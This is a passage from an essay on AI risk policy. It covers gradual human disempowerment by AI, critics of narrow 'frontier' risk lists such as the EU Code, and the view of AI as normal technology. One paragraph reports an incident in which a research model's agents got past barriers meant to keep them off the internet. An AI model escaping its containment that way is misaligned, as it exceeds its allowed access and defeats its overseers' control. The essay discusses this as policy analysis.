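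These changes can be hard to see in ordinary statistics. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labor for over a century. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 300 units while labor's share falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages rise from 60 to 90, so workers are better off even though their share has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. If the share falls to 10% instead, total wages drop to 30, half of what they were. Under what they call *absolute* disempowerment, which is worse still, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more.

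Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, this would move the problem rather than solve it. Citizens would depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them, so their welfare would rest on the government's continued goodwill. The researchers also think problems move between other areas of society, because companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion, which brings them more economic power.

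The critics dispute different steps of the argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay posted on an AI safety forum, guesses that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It also objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, given how selfish and incompetent people can be, and asks why societies couldn't deal with gradual problems as they appear. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted *Gradual Disempowerment* to include more concrete scenarios and more specific empirical claims.

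The most important question is whether people could respond in time. A takeover might become visible only when it is too late, whereas a falling wage share would be visible for years. Kulveit and colleagues aren't sure that people would notice, because growth and apparent prosperity could hide the shift in power. They also doubt that people who did notice could easily coordinate, since a country that held back could fall behind the others. This is a prediction about politics and might turn out to be wrong.

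In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both theories for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for describing societies that slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to what they *expect* a technology to do, so strikes, bans, new movements and open conflict could change its course well before the worst effects arrive. The lawsuits and proposed bans of 2026 are more consistent with his argument than with public passivity.

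Jedlička overstates the point a little. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in her account citizens do resist surveillance, although the government responds with more of it. Opposition also doesn't guarantee safety. He thinks conflict that people start in anticipation of advanced AI could be among the most serious disruptions, and no developer's list includes that either.

Testing a model before release would do little to reveal any of these harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, and concludes that much of the remedy lies downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs. The state laws' single-incident condition excludes most gradual loss of control. The marginal-risk calculation has a similar effect, because each company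 can truthfully say that withholding its own model would change almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's role in society as well as testing models. They would track AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount those systems spend without supervision, and the role of AI in drafting laws. Statistical agencies could collect some of this data now. Interpreting the data would be harder, since a company that lets software choose its suppliers may have given up control or may have bought a better tool.

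### Harms that people already suffer

In a 2024 commentary, *The Harms of Terminology*, Gina Helfrich argued that people should stop using the word "frontier" because it has colonial overtones and steers money and attention toward disasters that may never happen. Dropping the word wouldn't by itself change any test, but the definition behind it does have the second effect, because it leaves out harms that older models can cause just as well.

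The same dispute arose over the EU's Code. When the first draft appeared in late 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that its list of systemic risks put bias last and treated it narrowly, despite extensive research showing bias in existing models. The list also left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content, although CDT saw clear evidence that general-purpose models contribute to both.

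Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, welcomed the draft's aims of transparency and accountability in its *EU AI Act* (2024). In *Policy Thoughts in the EU AI Act Implementation*, its researcher Yacine Jernite, posting as yjernite, found the part on systemic risks "concerning" for small developers and for outsiders with a stake in the outcome. He wanted more attention to immediate large-scale risks and to collaborative solutions backed by evidence. He wrote that this would require developers to disclose enough about their design choices and about where people use their models. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft, from March 2025, kept two of the most problematic risk categories while weakening the transparency requirements.

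The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns by naming discrimination and sexual images among its examples, but providers can still drop those risks after analysis, unlike the four mandatory ones.

One reply from defenders of a narrow list is that other rules already deal with these harms. The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and data protection law covers many of CDT's privacy concerns. This reply is good where those rules work, but weaker where the fault lies in the general-purpose model, because an employer who buys a hiring product can't retrain the model it runs on.

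The other reply is that common harms, which bring in complaints every day, would draw attention away from rare ones. But a rare disaster doesn't always have the higher expected cost. If a million people a year each lose $500 to some AI-related harm, the loss is $500 million. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million. To justify putting the disaster first, someone has to argue that it would be impossible to recover from, or that nobody else is preparing for it. Both may well be true of an engineered pandemic.

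Addressing both concerns requires different experts, such as virologists to assess pathogens and discrimination specialists to work on biased hiring. Having both kinds of expertise matters more than ranking the concerns. If developers took Jernite's advice, they would identify risks from complaints and usage records as well as threat models, and publish enough for outsiders to find what they had missed.

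### Is the danger in the model or in its surroundings?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question the emphasis on models altogether. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both transformed the world. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. They argue that AI is a tool and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies.

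On this view, how dangerous a capability is depends only on how people deploy it and what defenses are in place. In phishing, for example, a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer will use it for marketing or for fraud, so email filters and browsers are a better place to stop the fraud.

Faster repairs can reduce the harm attackers do with the same model. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that runs on 100,000 servers, and attackers break into 200 unrepaired servers a day. They get into 6,000 servers if every owner installs the repair after 30 days, but only 600 if every owner installs it after three. If a better model finds ten such flaws, the total is 6,000 again even with the quick repairs, so defense can offset capability only if it improves as fast.

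The cyber findings of 2026 give the theory some support but also raise doubts about it on this point. OpenAI's researchers used a model to find 81 flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla has repaired many of them. But Astra's jump in ability over its predecessor took months, and most organizations can't speed up their repairs tenfold in that time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly because institutions adapt slowly. That applies to defenders too, whereas a criminal gang doesn't have to go through a procurement department and can adopt a new model the day it comes out.

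The Hugging Face break-in also supports both sides. OpenAI's missing monitoring and safeguards made it more likely, which fits the view that surroundings matter most. But the research model never reached customers, and its agents got through barriers meant to keep them off the internet. A weaker model in the same badly guarded environment would probably have stayed inside. When a model can get onto the internet by itself, its surroundings partly depend on its abilities, so a tester can't assess the two separately.

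In one direct reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens says the essay has significant flaws and is popular mainly because people wish it were true. People may wish that, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

A developer that accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view would still test its models, but would put more effort into assessing the defenses against each threat. It would ask how quickly the likely victims can repair their software, whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, and who would notice an attack in progress. The answers vary by place and year, so the same model could be an acceptable risk in a country with well-defended hospitals and an unacceptable one elsewhere. A capability threshold can't reflect that difference, but it is easier to apply because a developer can test its own model before release and can't make the world's hospitals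 update their computers.
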